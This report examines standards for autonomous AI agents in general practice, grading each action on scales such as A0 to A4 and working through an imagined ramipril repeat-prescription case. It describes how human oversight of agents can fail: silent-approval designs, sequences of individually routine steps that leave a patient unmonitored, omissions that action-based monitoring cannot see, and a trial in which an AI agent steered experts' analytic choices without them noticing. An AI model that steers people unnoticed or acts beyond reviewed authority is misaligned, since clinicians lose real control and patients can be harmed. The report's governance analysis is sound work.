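# Standards for autonomous AI agents in primary care: action limits, audit trails and human authority

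## AI agents in primary care and the call for standards

Primary care is the part of a health system that people turn to first and keep returning to. In Britain it centres on the general practitioner (GP), and in the United States on the family doctor or primary care physician, who work with nurses, pharmacists and reception staff. These practices treat common illnesses, manage long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, decide who needs a hospital specialist, and often prescribe for the same person for decades. Software built on AI models has begun to take over some of this work. Most of it drafts text for a clinician to check, but some renews prescriptions, files hospital letters or keeps the lists of patients due for a blood test, sometimes without a clinician approving each step. In August 2026 Burnett Edgar, an English general practice that runs software of this kind,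 asked national bodies to publish standards for it.

### Why the work suits software that acts

A primary care practice keeps each patient's test results, diagnoses, letters and past prescriptions in an electronic health record (EHR), the computer system it also uses to issue orders and prescriptions. A program with access to the EHR can compare a new request with ten years of the patient's history. Many of the practice's decisions are small and recurring, such as whether to issue a repeat prescription, whether a patient is due a check, and which letters need a doctor and which only need filing. Practices already handle a good deal of this work by written protocol, and staff without medical training do some of it.

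*Sovereignty or Servitude?*, written for the Burnett Edgar practice under the Substack account name mfamingp, grants that ambient scribes (programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note) are useful. It cites NHS England pilots in which they halved documentation time, saving about 47 minutes per clinician shift, but that time is saved within consultations. It also cites tracking work by the Royal College of General Practitioners, which found that GPs spend around a third of their time on unnecessary workload and bureaucracy. The paper argues that most of this burden falls between consultations, in recall lists, payment claims, missing diagnostic codes, documents nobody has acted on, and the monitoring of "shared-care" drugs, which a hospital specialist starts and the GP then prescribes. A scribe cannot help with this work because no clinician is present to switch it on. The claim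 about where most of the burden falls is the practice's own, though few GPs would find it surprising.

### What makes software an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. A tool is any other program the model can operate, such as an electronic health record (EHR) that it writes to, a booking system or a text-message service. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, similarly describes agentic systems as combining reasoning with planning, memory, retrieval, tool use and sequential action. It contrasts them with conversational systems, which answer one question at a time.

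Suppose a hospital writes to a practice asking it to repeat a patient's blood test in six weeks. An ambient scribe would not help, because there is no consultation to write up. Decision support software, which only advises, might show a reminder the next time a doctor opens the record, but the doctor would have to act on it. An agent could read the letter, file it, book the test, text the patient, and check in week seven whether a result had come back.

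Such an agent can work in two ways, with gradations between them. Under case-specific authorization, it prepares the booking and waits for a clinician to approve it for that patient. In a delegated action, it makes the booking itself under a policy that a clinician approved in advance. Case-specific authorization gives a person the chance to notice that the hospital wrote to the wrong practice. Nobody checks a delegated action as it happens, so the policy and the software must already include whatever safeguards the task needs.

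A product's name may not show whether a practice has a scribe or an agent. Heidi began as a scribe, and One Care, a federation of general practices around Bristol, uses it. In Healthcare Today's *‘Game changing’ AI platform is transforming GPs’ working lives* (2026), the federation's deputy digital director, Morgan Daly, credits it with giving doctors more time for patients. In October 2026 the company launched Heidi II, which Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, describes as a move from passive documentation to an "active agentic execution layer". This is a vendor's announcement, not evidence of how well the agents perform, but it means a practice could buy a scribe one year and have an agent the next, under the same brand and perhaps the same contract.

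Other services fall near the line between advice and action. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reports that Tampa General Hospital in Florida and the company K Health plan a virtual primary care service for early 2027. AI will collect each patient's history and symptoms before the visit, but a physician will still see every patient. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI planned for the NHS App will direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year. It adds that health leaders question the evidence behind the tool. On a strict reading this is advice, because sending someone to a pharmacy changes nothing in the record, but it goes straight to the patient, and a person wrongly sent to a pharmacy may not see a doctor that week.

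### Burnett Edgar's agents

By its own account, Burnett Edgar has gone further than any of these. According to mfamingp, a network of specialised agents keeps the shared-care monitoring lists and recall schedules up to date, reads and files incoming documents, and finds patients eligible for "enhanced services", extra work that the NHS pays practices for separately. Other agents reconcile payment claims, track staff training and absence, and monitor stock levels and the vaccine fridge. Patient data and the AI that analyses it stay on hardware inside the building.

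The results are the practice's own figures. mfamingp reports that in its first months the enhanced-services agent found nearly £29,000 of clinical work that staff had completed and never claimed for, and that the register agents rebuilt monitoring coverage for every shared-care patient. Both are plausible, and the second matters clinically, since a patient who drops off a monitoring list may go without blood tests for years. But the £29,000 partly reflects how badly the old claims process worked, and multiplying such gains across 6,000 practices, as the paper suggests, assumes that the others have a similar backlog. The paper also gives no error counts, which a regulator would want first, such as how many letters an agent misfiled or how often a clinician reversed what an agent had done.

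The paper also describes control in two ways that conflict. It says that every action is logged, reversible and subordinate to a policy written by clinicians, and sums this up as "AI proposes. Clinicians decide." But it also calls for agents that act within policy around the clock, when no clinician is present. An agent cannot both leave an action for a clinician to decide and carry it out with no clinician there. If it files a letter at three in the morning, the clinician made the decision earlier, by allowing it to file letters of that kind, and the outcome depends mostly on how good that decision was.

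This is perhaps why the paper ends by calling on national bodies to publish standards for autonomous agents in primary care, covering "policy bounds, audit trails, human authority". "Policy bounds" refers to what this report calls an action policy, the written statement of what an agent may do, for which patients, under which conditions, and when it must stop or hand over. An audit trail is the time-ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct what an agent did, on what information and under whose authority. Human authority means that an identified person has the power, the knowledge and the time to approve, change, stop or reverse what the agent does.

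Burnett Edgar has a stake in the standards it calls for, because it both develops and deploys its agents and would benefit from a standard modelled on its own design. Its paper is largely an argument against renting AI from outside companies. As evidence, it lists three tools that UK clinicians lost or never got within about a fortnight in April and May 2026, including OpenEvidence, a medical search service that withdrew from the UK and the EU. To its credit, the paper acknowledges that most practices lack the resources to run systems like Burnett Edgar's securely. A closing note thanks an AI agent for structuring the text.

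### How much autonomy there is in practice

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. Nearly all reported that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One called today's systems "0% autonomous". The interviewees attributed the need for oversight to liability and the lack of any social framework for letting fallible software act alone, as well as to technical weakness.

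They did not agree on what "agentic" means either. Developers spoke of planning, memory and the use of tools, while those closer to patients tended to mean a fixed workflow that runs by itself. A professor of medicine remarked that each year the industry promises agents will do what the models failed to do the year before. The disagreement is a problem for anyone drafting a standard, because if the duties attach to "agentic AI", a vendor can argue that its product does or does not qualify. It seems safer to attach them to what the software does, such as writing to a record or sending a prescription to a pharmacy.

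By these accounts, the tasks that agents handled well were low-risk and well defined: documentation, billing, scheduling, and prior authorization, the American procedure by which an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. Much of what Burnett Edgar describes is work of this kind. The practice has automated tasks that the interviewees considered ready for automation, so the two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests.

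That layer may not be low in risk. One interviewee, who runs a healthcare AI company, warned that entering AI-written histories into permanent records without human oversight would, over enough patients, produce terrible mistakes. Recall lists are also administrative, but leaving a patient off one is a clinical error. Another interviewee thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room. That holds only if somebody follows up, and follow-up is one of the jobs practices are now giving to agents.

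Three limits of the study matter here. Most participants came from academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions; the list includes a nurse practitioner but nobody described as a family doctor, and no patients or regulators took part. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not observe clinics. The interviews also ended in December 2025. Utah now runs pilots in which AI renews some prescriptions, so the finding that no clinical system acts fully on its own needs at least that qualification, though it still holds generally. In June 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, chose teams for a three-year programme in cardiovascular care. They are to build what Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, describes as the first autonomous AI agent with authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA),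 the US device regulator.

AI use in the broad sense is common among US physicians. In November 2026 Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. According to the headline of Doximity's own release, few have clear rules for it. For primary care alone, Yesil (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent*, puts daily use at 75 per cent, up from 45 per cent in mid-2025, with 91 per cent of clinicians insisting on direct control over AI-assisted clinical decisions. The primary care figures call for some caution because they come from Elation Health, which sells record systems to primary care practices.

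The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is more useful than the surveys above because it asked what physicians used AI for. It questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered, 72 per cent used AI for at least one purpose, up from 48 per cent in 2024. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39 per cent), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30 per cent). Nineteen per cent used it to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician normally reads such output before anything happens, so a high figure for "AI use" is weak evidence of how many practices have delegated an action to software, which none of the surveys cited here measured.

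Expectations go well beyond that. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reported the consultancy McKinsey's claim that AI can already perform 16 to 22 per cent of US outpatient care, in the same week that physicians were objecting to the health secretary's praise of AI second opinions. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, reported that an executive from a wearables company spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors" at an industry conference in November. Heath (2026), in *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI*, put health AI investment at $3.7 billion, more than double the year before, with front-office work among the most popular new areas. A practice would most naturally start by delegating this kind of work.

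### What people mean by a standard

Burnett Edgar's paper asks for "standards" without specifying what sort, and the word covers several instruments that bind different people.

Statutes and court decisions settle who may prescribe and who pays when a patient is harmed. In the commentary *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, Zhang, Mohindroo and colleagues (2025), two academics and two clinicians at an NHS practice, call for legislation that defines liability for AI-assisted decisions, together with professional guidelines. Device regulation, a specialised branch of law, determines whether software counts as a medical device and, if so, what its maker must show about safety and performance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it in the UK, and mfamingp blames the MHRA's medical-device boundary for several companies' decision to shut out UK clinicians.

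Professional rules come from the bodies that license clinicians or represent their specialties. They apply to individual doctors and nurses, who can lose the right to practise, but not to software companies. Health services also issue guidance to organisations. NHS England's 2026 guidance on ambient scribes, which are software that writes notes, requires organisations to assess where a product comes from, tell patients about it and respect a refusal, according to mfamingp's summary.

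A technical standard is a specification that engineers can test a product against. FHIR, for instance, is a widely used standard for passing data such as medication lists from one health record system to another. A similar standard could specify which fields an agent's log must contain. Technical standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory.

Contracts are the quickest way to introduce standards. In its paper, Burnett Edgar urges practices to include terms on data location and audit access in every AI purchase, which a practice could start doing immediately. However, a single practice has little bargaining power with a large supplier, and purchasing terms would not cover practices that build their own agents, as Burnett Edgar does.

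### A repeat prescription for ramipril

This report uses one imagined case throughout. A 68-year-old woman has taken the same dose of ramipril, 5 mg once a day, for three years to treat high blood pressure. It is a repeat prescription, which means her GP has agreed to it in advance and she requests each new supply without a consultation.

Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor. It blocks the enzyme that produces a hormone which narrows blood vessels, so the vessels relax and blood pressure falls. The same effect can slow the rate at which the kidneys filter blood and make the body retain potassium. Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, often with no symptoms beforehand. Clinicians therefore test kidney function and potassium before treatment, a week or two after starting or changing the dose, and then periodically, commonly once a year in a stable patient. Going without the drug is also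 risky, because blood pressure rises again.

On a Monday morning she uses an app to ask for another 28 days' supply. She has five tablets left. Her last blood test was normal, but it was thirteen months ago, and the practice requires one every twelve months. An AI agent receives the request. It can read her record, send a prescription to her pharmacy, book a blood test, message her, and pass the case to a named GP, who is seeing other patients until one o'clock.

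## Grading autonomy action by action

The agent could handle the ramipril request in several ways before the GP is free at one o'clock. It could point out that the blood test is a month overdue and leave the rest to the GP, prepare a prescription for the GP to sign, or send the prescription to the pharmacy and book the test by itself. If the GP signs each prescription, a standard mainly has to ensure that the GP is in a position to judge it. If the agent sends prescriptions by itself, the standard also has to require evidence that the agent chooses well, set the conditions under which it must stop, and specify who is responsible for the result. A regulator needs to know which arrangement a practice uses before it can assign these duties.

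There is no agreed way to tell autonomous AI from assistive AI. Undated slides on a State of Utah website list "Defining autonomous AI vs assistive AI" as a regulatory gap. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) count unclear autonomy thresholds among the problems multistep agents create.

### Why the product is the wrong unit

One grade per product is not enough, because the same product can hold very different amounts of authority. Doctronic supplies the AI in one of Utah's prescription-renewal pilots. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that the pilot was still in an initial phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorizes every request. If a later phase drops that step, the AI will have much more authority, though the software may not change.

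An agent's authority can also vary from patient to patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that one tool act alone for some patients and only support the clinician for others. A practice might let its agent renew ramipril on its own when the patient's blood test is in date, but require a clinician's signature when it is not. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a 2026 roadmap for kidney care, likewise sets thresholds task by task for what runs automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must escalate. It lists spotting a missing test as a low-risk task that can run automatically.

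Grading what the software is able to do does not help either. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds on a similar distinction, with five levels that reflect how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on. If a practice has a model good enough to adjust blood pressure treatment but allows it only to draft letters, the model needs the safeguards for drafting letters.

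### The levels from A0 to A4

Liu and Liu (2026) offer the most useful scale for primary care so far in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They grade a "task-action pair" within the workflow where a health organisation uses it. In the ramipril case, the task is renewing a repeat prescription, one possible action is sending it to the pharmacy, and the workflow includes who sees the request, when they see it, and what power they have to stop it.

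An action's autonomy level depends only on whether the software has authority to execute it and whether a person must authorize it in the particular case. Three other features describe the arrangement but do not affect the level: decision influence (how much the software's output shapes what people decide), temporal reach (how far its effects extend over time) and scope adaptability (how much the range of what it does can change).

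At A0, informational support, the agent shows the GP the last potassium result and its date. At A1, advisory decision support, it recommends 28 more days of ramipril and a repeat blood test, and the GP writes the prescription and books the test. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it fills in the prescription and the test booking, and the GP releases them with a click.

A3 is bounded delegated action. The agent sends the prescription without a clinician reviewing the request, because a pre-approved policy allows one further supply when the last result was normal and the test is less than two months overdue. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, the agent would manage the woman's blood pressure over months, adjusting the dose as readings came in and deciding when to test again.

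Liu and Liu number their levels of autonomy, but they treat moving up as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task indefinitely. They attach to the levels a record of what the agent may do and a safety case that bases its authority on evidence from the place where it works.

### Where software starts to prepare, and where it starts to act

A clinician approves the action at both A1 and A2, but the agent's mistakes can get through more easily at A2. Suppose the agent has picked up 10 mg from an old letter, when the woman takes 5 mg. At A1 the GP has to write the prescription, probably with the current dose on the screen. At A2 the wrong dose is already in the form, and it goes to the pharmacy unless the GP notices. Liu and Liu therefore require authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and case-specific. Approving forty renewals with one click, without opening any of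 them, would be unlikely to meet that standard.

An agent needs authorization for each case at A2 but acts under delegated authority at A3. Baydili and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that drafting a set of orders and placing an order are different levels of agency. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also from 2026, treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one, where regulatory and safety requirements begin to intensify.

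A policy approved in advance cannot take account of what a patient says later. The GP approved the renewal policy in September, and in December the woman might type into the app that she has started taking ibuprofen for her knee. Taking ibuprofen with ramipril can harm the kidneys, but only the policy and the software could prevent another 28 tablets from being issued.

The autonomy level does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. An agent could book the blood test and send the prescription, both at A3. The practice can cancel the booking, but it cannot undo the prescription once the patient has swallowed a tablet. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that who must approve an action depends on the system's design, but reversibility is a property of the action. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates autonomy and impact separately and uses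 the combination to set how strict the controls should be. A clinical standard needs both ratings, because a rule based on autonomy alone would treat the booking and the prescription alike.

### Other scales, and what "level 3" means in each

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels for language models in medicine. At L0, a model explains what an MRI scan is. At L1, it extracts the medication list from a discharge note, and at L2 it advises whether a particular patient should have the scan. At L3, it gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for sign-off. The scale is a guide to testing. Exam questions are useful evidence about a model at L0 or L1, but an agent at L3 also needs tests of how safely it uses tools.

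The scale has no level for delegated actions, so it doesn't cover an agent that renews ramipril on its own. At the lower end, it is finer than the A0 to A4 gradient because it separates general explanation from the reworking of a patient's record. That distinction makes sense in primary care, where a wrong dose in a summary can carry over into every later prescription.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) defines three levels of autonomy. At the second, a clinician reviews the agent's output before any clinical action. At the third, the agent runs whole clinical workflows with minimal oversight, which the paper says no current system fully achieves. An agent that only sends routine prescription renewals, without review, fits neither level. Practices are likely to delegate narrow jobs like this first, so the scheme lacks the level they would need most.

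The same level number means different things in different papers. "Level 3" means a draft awaiting sign-off for Ye and colleagues, the start of delegated execution in the dentistry framework, and nearly complete independence in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. *Separating Capability from Permission* uses "A3" for multistep tasks that the agent executes while a human supervises and can interrupt. A contract for "level 3 autonomy" could therefore require a GP to sign off everything or nothing.

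Feng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by naming each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. However, they allow the user to be another AI. A clinical standard would have to rule that out, or a vendor could have one agent approve another's work and call the result confirmed.

Hospitals more often describe the human's position relative to a "loop". Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, presented one version in May 2026, according to the analytics company Healthmonix. With a human in the loop, the AI suggests and the clinician verifies before acting. With a human on the loop, the AI acts within defined bounds and the clinician reviews afterwards. In what Singh calls the agentic generation, people set guardrails and govern the system as a whole rather than each transaction.

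UC San Diego's AI telephones patients to prepare them for a colonoscopy. It had made more than 4,000 calls by May, and no-shows fell from between 10 and 15 per cent to about 6 per cent, though the account has no comparison group. Placing a call is itself an action, so it belongs at A3 if no clinician approves each one, even though the information patients hear might suggest A0.

Others use the loop phrases differently. In a diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, a human on the loop supervises while the AI acts and steps in if necessary, whereas Singh's on-the-loop clinician reviews afterwards. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) applies "human-on-the-loop" to an agent that prepares low-risk work for a clinician to review, which seems much closer to Singh's human in the loop. AMIA's proposed policy also extends "human-in-the-loop" to design, governance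 and learning, so a committee that meets twice a year might count. The phrases are fine in conversation, but a binding rule should state whether review comes before, during or after the action.

Utah lawmakers have started drafting such a rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation of 24 November that defines three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision. A directive system follows a written, approved protocol and can act before a provider has looked at the case. The third class, integrated autonomous systems, covers software that makes a diagnosis, gives treatment or issues a prescription when no provider meaningfully reviews what it does. The table shows approximate matches between the schemes.

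| What the agent does | Liu and Liu | Ye and colleagues | Singh | Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | A0 | L0, or L1 if it reworks the patient's record | No separate level | Assistive |
| Recommends a course for this patient | A1 | L2 | In the loop | Assistive |
| Prepares an order that a clinician releases | A2 | L3 | In the loop | Assistive |
| Acts under a policy approved in advance | A3 | None | On the loop or agentic | Directive or integrated autonomous |
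| Manages treatment and adapts it over time | A4 | None | Agentic | Integrated autonomous |

Utah's first class does not distinguish advice from a prepared order, so it covers both a suggested diagnosis and a one-click prescription. The other two classes seem to overlap. An agent that renews ramipril under a written protocol, with a clinician checking only a sample, fits the description of a directive system and also prescribes without meaningful review. For now the overlap may not matter much, because the draft allows both classes only under a temporary agreement with the state.

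### Cases that strain the levels

Suppose the agent puts the ramipril prescription in the GP's inbox at nine on Monday, with a note that it will go to the pharmacy at nine on Tuesday unless the GP objects. On Liu and Liu's definition this is A3, though a vendor might well call it human-confirmed. A2 requires explicit authorization, and silence doesn't show whether the GP read the note and agreed or was off sick. Utah's draft leads to the same result, since Nonalgorithmic reports that an output that goes ahead unless the clinician stops it has not had meaningful review. The practical test is whether the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

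The arrangement may still be reasonable. A day's notice is safer than none, and requiring a signature could leave the woman without treatment, because she has only five tablets left and the prescription could wait in an inbox until next week. The practice should grade the arrangement as A3 and then decide whether A3 is acceptable for this drug.

Filing a hospital letter as needing no action produces no order and changes no treatment, but it takes the letter out of the queue where a clinician would have read it. If the letter's fourth paragraph contains a request for a potassium test in two weeks, an agent that files the letter has in effect decided against the test. Filing such letters without anyone confirming the agent's judgment is a delegated action at A3. If the agent only labels the letter and a clinician still reads it, the level is A1.

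An omission of this kind is hard to catch because, as Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a missed follow-up may leave no event for action-based monitoring to detect. They also distinguish reversing an action from recovering the patient's care. Staff can reopen a filed letter in seconds, but they won't if they don't know there is a reason to. A standard that grades actions should therefore count closing a task, or marking it as needing nothing, as an action.

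Recall lists fit the scale less well. Suppose an agent ranks 200 patients who are due a blood pressure review, and the practice can see 20 a week. The agent only produces the list, and receptionists make the calls, starting from the top, which suggests A0 or A1. Yet the patient in 180th place waits about nine weeks because of a ranking that a clinician may never have examined. Approving each case separately does not solve this, because moving one patient up moves another down.

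It may also be unclear whose decision the ranking is. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, from November 2026, argues that regulators, institutions and professionals can each approve a system without anyone taking responsibility for publicly justifying its choices about thresholds and priority. It adds that individual consent cannot authorize every consequence of such a system. The safest reading is that a ranking staff follow without review is a delegated action, and that a named clinician must approve the rule behind it. The five levels do not require that reading, and another assessor could reasonably choose A1 with high decision influence.

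The remaining difficulty is that actions that are acceptable individually can cause harm in sequence. Liu and Liu imagine a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents clots but requires regular blood tests because too much causes bleeding. The patient is travelling when a test is due. Under an approved protocol, the agent moves the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the completed contact task. Each step is defensible provided the patient qualifies for the delay and monitoring continues. But if closing the task removes the only reminder, the patient goes on taking warfarin without anyone monitoring its effect.

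Something similar could happen with ramipril. The agent issues 28 days' supply and books the overdue test, the woman misses the appointment, and the agent books another and issues again. If the agent assesses each request separately and the policy sets no firm limit on how late the test can be, six rounds take her from thirteen months without a test to about eighteen. She is then taking the drug without monitoring, although every step was a routine renewal or booking and no clinician chose the change.

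Grading single actions cannot detect this. Liu and Liu suggest tracking, among other things, how many consequential actions the agent has taken since a clinician last reassessed the patient. They would also suspend or narrow the agent's authority when conditions no longer support it, until someone renews it. Nobody has yet tested either proposal in practice. A course of linked actions seems to need its own level as well as one for each step. If an agent chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones, and the effects last for months, the course begins to look like A4 even if every step is A3.

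### Influence behind a signature

The levels depend on who has formal authority. A critic could say this is the wrong measure, because a GP may sign whatever the agent prepares. The agent would then be making the decision in practice, although the paperwork would attribute it to the doctor.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2026, gives this worry some support. Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and made a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.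 More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer when they explained their choices.

The participants were analysts, not doctors, and following the agent was not a mistake because both options were defensible. The trial does not show how often a GP would accept a wrong dose. It does suggest that experts with full authority can let software settle open questions without noticing. Primary care has many such questions, such as whether to raise a dose now or wait a month.

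*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review from November 2026, reaches a compatible conclusion from clinical studies: a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself show that the reviewer has real authority. The reviewer also needs information, time, competence and a practical ability to stop the process.

Liu and Liu's framework partly meets the objection. It records decision influence separately from the level, requires approval at A2 to be informed, and adds controls for effective review. Keeping influence separate is sensible because the same software would otherwise move up a level whenever a tired GP took over the inbox. But it also means that two A2 arrangements can differ greatly in how much the human contributes. A standard that relaxed its requirements whenever a human had signed off would therefore make the mistake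 the critic describes.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, proposes that developers report four dimensions, including how far a workflow proceeds without input and who approves high-risk actions, because a single label can hide differences. Such a profile is more informative than a single level, but it would be harder for a legislator to attach a duty to it.

### Would two assessors choose the same level?

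Nobody yet knows whether the classification is reliable. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their worked examples illustrate how to classify a system but do not establish reliability, and they call for independent evaluation of agreement.

Such a study would give assessors the same workflow descriptions and compare their grades, and the choice of statistic would matter. Suppose two assessors grade 100 actions, most of them plainly A2. Each assigns five to A3, but only one action is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

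κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is poor. Ye and colleagues caution that kappa can look low despite high raw agreement when one category is much more common than the others. The low figure is fair in this example because the assessors agreed on only one of the nine actions that at least one of them thought were delegated.

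A useful study would include many borderline workflows, such as silent approvals and recall lists, and report disagreements between A2 and A3 separately. Its assessors should have no stake in the result. If A3 carries heavier duties, a vendor grading its own product has an incentive to cite any signature in the workflow as grounds for A2.

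## What an action policy must specify

When an agent renews ramipril at A3, its action policy must cover whatever a clinician would have checked. Nurses and pharmacists have supplied medicines under written rules for decades, and policy writers can learn from how those rules worked and how they deteriorated.

### How clinicians already delegate by written rule

American clinics use standing orders, documents in which a physician authorizes staff to act for any patient who meets stated conditions. *Rebuilding the Standing Prescription Renewal Orders* (2019) describes those at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where nurses began renewing prescriptions this way in 2009. Every order began with the same rules. The drug had to be on the patient's active medication list, the patient had to have visited the clinic in the past 12 months, and nurses could not renew controlled substances. Nurses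 also could not change the drug, dose, route, frequency, quantity or prescriber. Clinics then added conditions for particular groups of drugs. One clinic let nurses renew omeprazole and similar stomach-acid drugs unless the patient had osteoporosis or took clopidogrel, which prevents clots.

A refill protocol ("refill" is the American term for a repeat supply) turns such conditions into yes-or-no checks that the EHR runs for each request. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* describes how Penn Medicine, an academic health system, built these checks. Some test whether the last blood test is recent enough, and others whether the result was in range. If any check fails, the whole request fails. If a test is overdue, staff can prepare the order for it before a clinician decides, but an abnormal result goes straight to the clinician. Similarly, a standing order from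 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) sends a warfarin request to the clinic's nurse if the patient has had no clotting test in the last two months.

The British instrument closest to an action policy is the patient group direction, which allows health professionals to supply a medicine to a defined group of patients without a prescription for each one. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012, Schedule 16* (2012) lists 17 particulars that every direction must contain. They include the period when the direction is in effect, who is eligible, who is excluded, any limit on quantity, the maximum dose, when to seek a doctor's advice, what follow-up the patient needs and what records to keep. A regulator could use that list as a starting template for action policies.

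However, British practices should not use patient group directions to supply ramipril for high blood pressure. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS in England, tells them not to use these directions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, or for medicines that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring. A practice therefore could not cite patient group directions as proof that the NHS already accepts this kind of delegation. But the guidance does not settle whether an agent may renew ramipril, because a direction replaces a prescription, while a renewal continues one that a GP has already written. American standing orders are a closer precedent because they do cover long-term drugs.

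### What does not carry over to software

These instruments rely on the person who follows them. NICE's *Patient group directions* restricts the use of such directions to named and authorised registered professionals. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *An Explanation of the Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995) sets out 11 requirements for the written procedures under which the state's nurses perform medical functions. Each procedure must specify any training the nurse needs and provide a way to evaluate the nurse's competence at the start and afterwards. A nurse who performs these functions without being competent to do so is grossly negligent, and the board can discipline her.

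Software has no professional licence that can be revoked. The closest equivalent to naming a nurse in the policy is probably naming a software version. The policy would identify the AI model and surrounding software that the practice tested, and would lapse if the supplier changed either. This would be inconvenient, because suppliers update their products often and the practice would have to repeat its tests each time. The tests would still be needed because an update can change an agent overnight in ways that a nurse would not change.

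Rules for nurses also leave gaps that nurses fill with their own judgment. A nurse at Vanderbilt with a valid renewal could still pause because the patient had sounded confused on the telephone. An AI model might notice this too, but a practice cannot count on it. The policy therefore has to define words such as "stable" and "recent" as numbers that software can compare with a field in the record. Vanderbilt's original orders were free text that staff printed, signed and scanned, so software could not enforce them. When the team rebuilt the orders, it reduced 379 differently worded criteria to 21, which suggests that a renewal policy needs a fairly small vocabulary.

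Some safeguards are not part of the written rule. Penn left drug interactions out of its refill protocols because another part of its EHR already warned about them. That works when a person is looking at the screen and can see the warning, but an agent that issues prescriptions through a software connection may never receive it, so the agent's policy has to require the interaction check explicitly.

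The people who write the rule may also have to change. A UK government guide, also called *Patient group directions*, recommends that the group writing a direction include a doctor, a pharmacist and a representative of the profession that will use it. No profession uses an agent's policy in that sense, so the third member could be someone who has seen the agent misread records.

### Default denial

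Under default denial, an agent may do only what its policy lists. The alternative is to list what the agent must not do and allow the rest. The two approaches differ only in cases the policy's author did not consider. Suppose the policy bars the agent from changing doses and from prescribing controlled drugs, and the pharmacy runs out of ramipril. With a list of prohibitions, the agent could switch the patient to perindopril, a similar drug with different doses, because the list does not mention substitutions. Under default denial, it has to ask the GP. Utah's prescription pilots apply the same principle by working from lists of permitted drugs.

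Default denial must also cover missing information. If the policy requires a normal potassium result and the field is blank, the condition is not met.

The drawback is that a person must deal with everything the policy leaves out. At Penn, 58 per cent of refill requests passed a protocol, 24 per cent failed one, and 18 per cent involved a drug with no protocol. Primary care physicians receive 10 to 25 refill requests a day on average, so at Penn's rates between four and ten of them would still need individual attention. Penn's clinicians also cosign the requests that pass. The 58 per cent therefore measures how often requests clearly meet the written rules, not how often approving them without a clinician would be safe.

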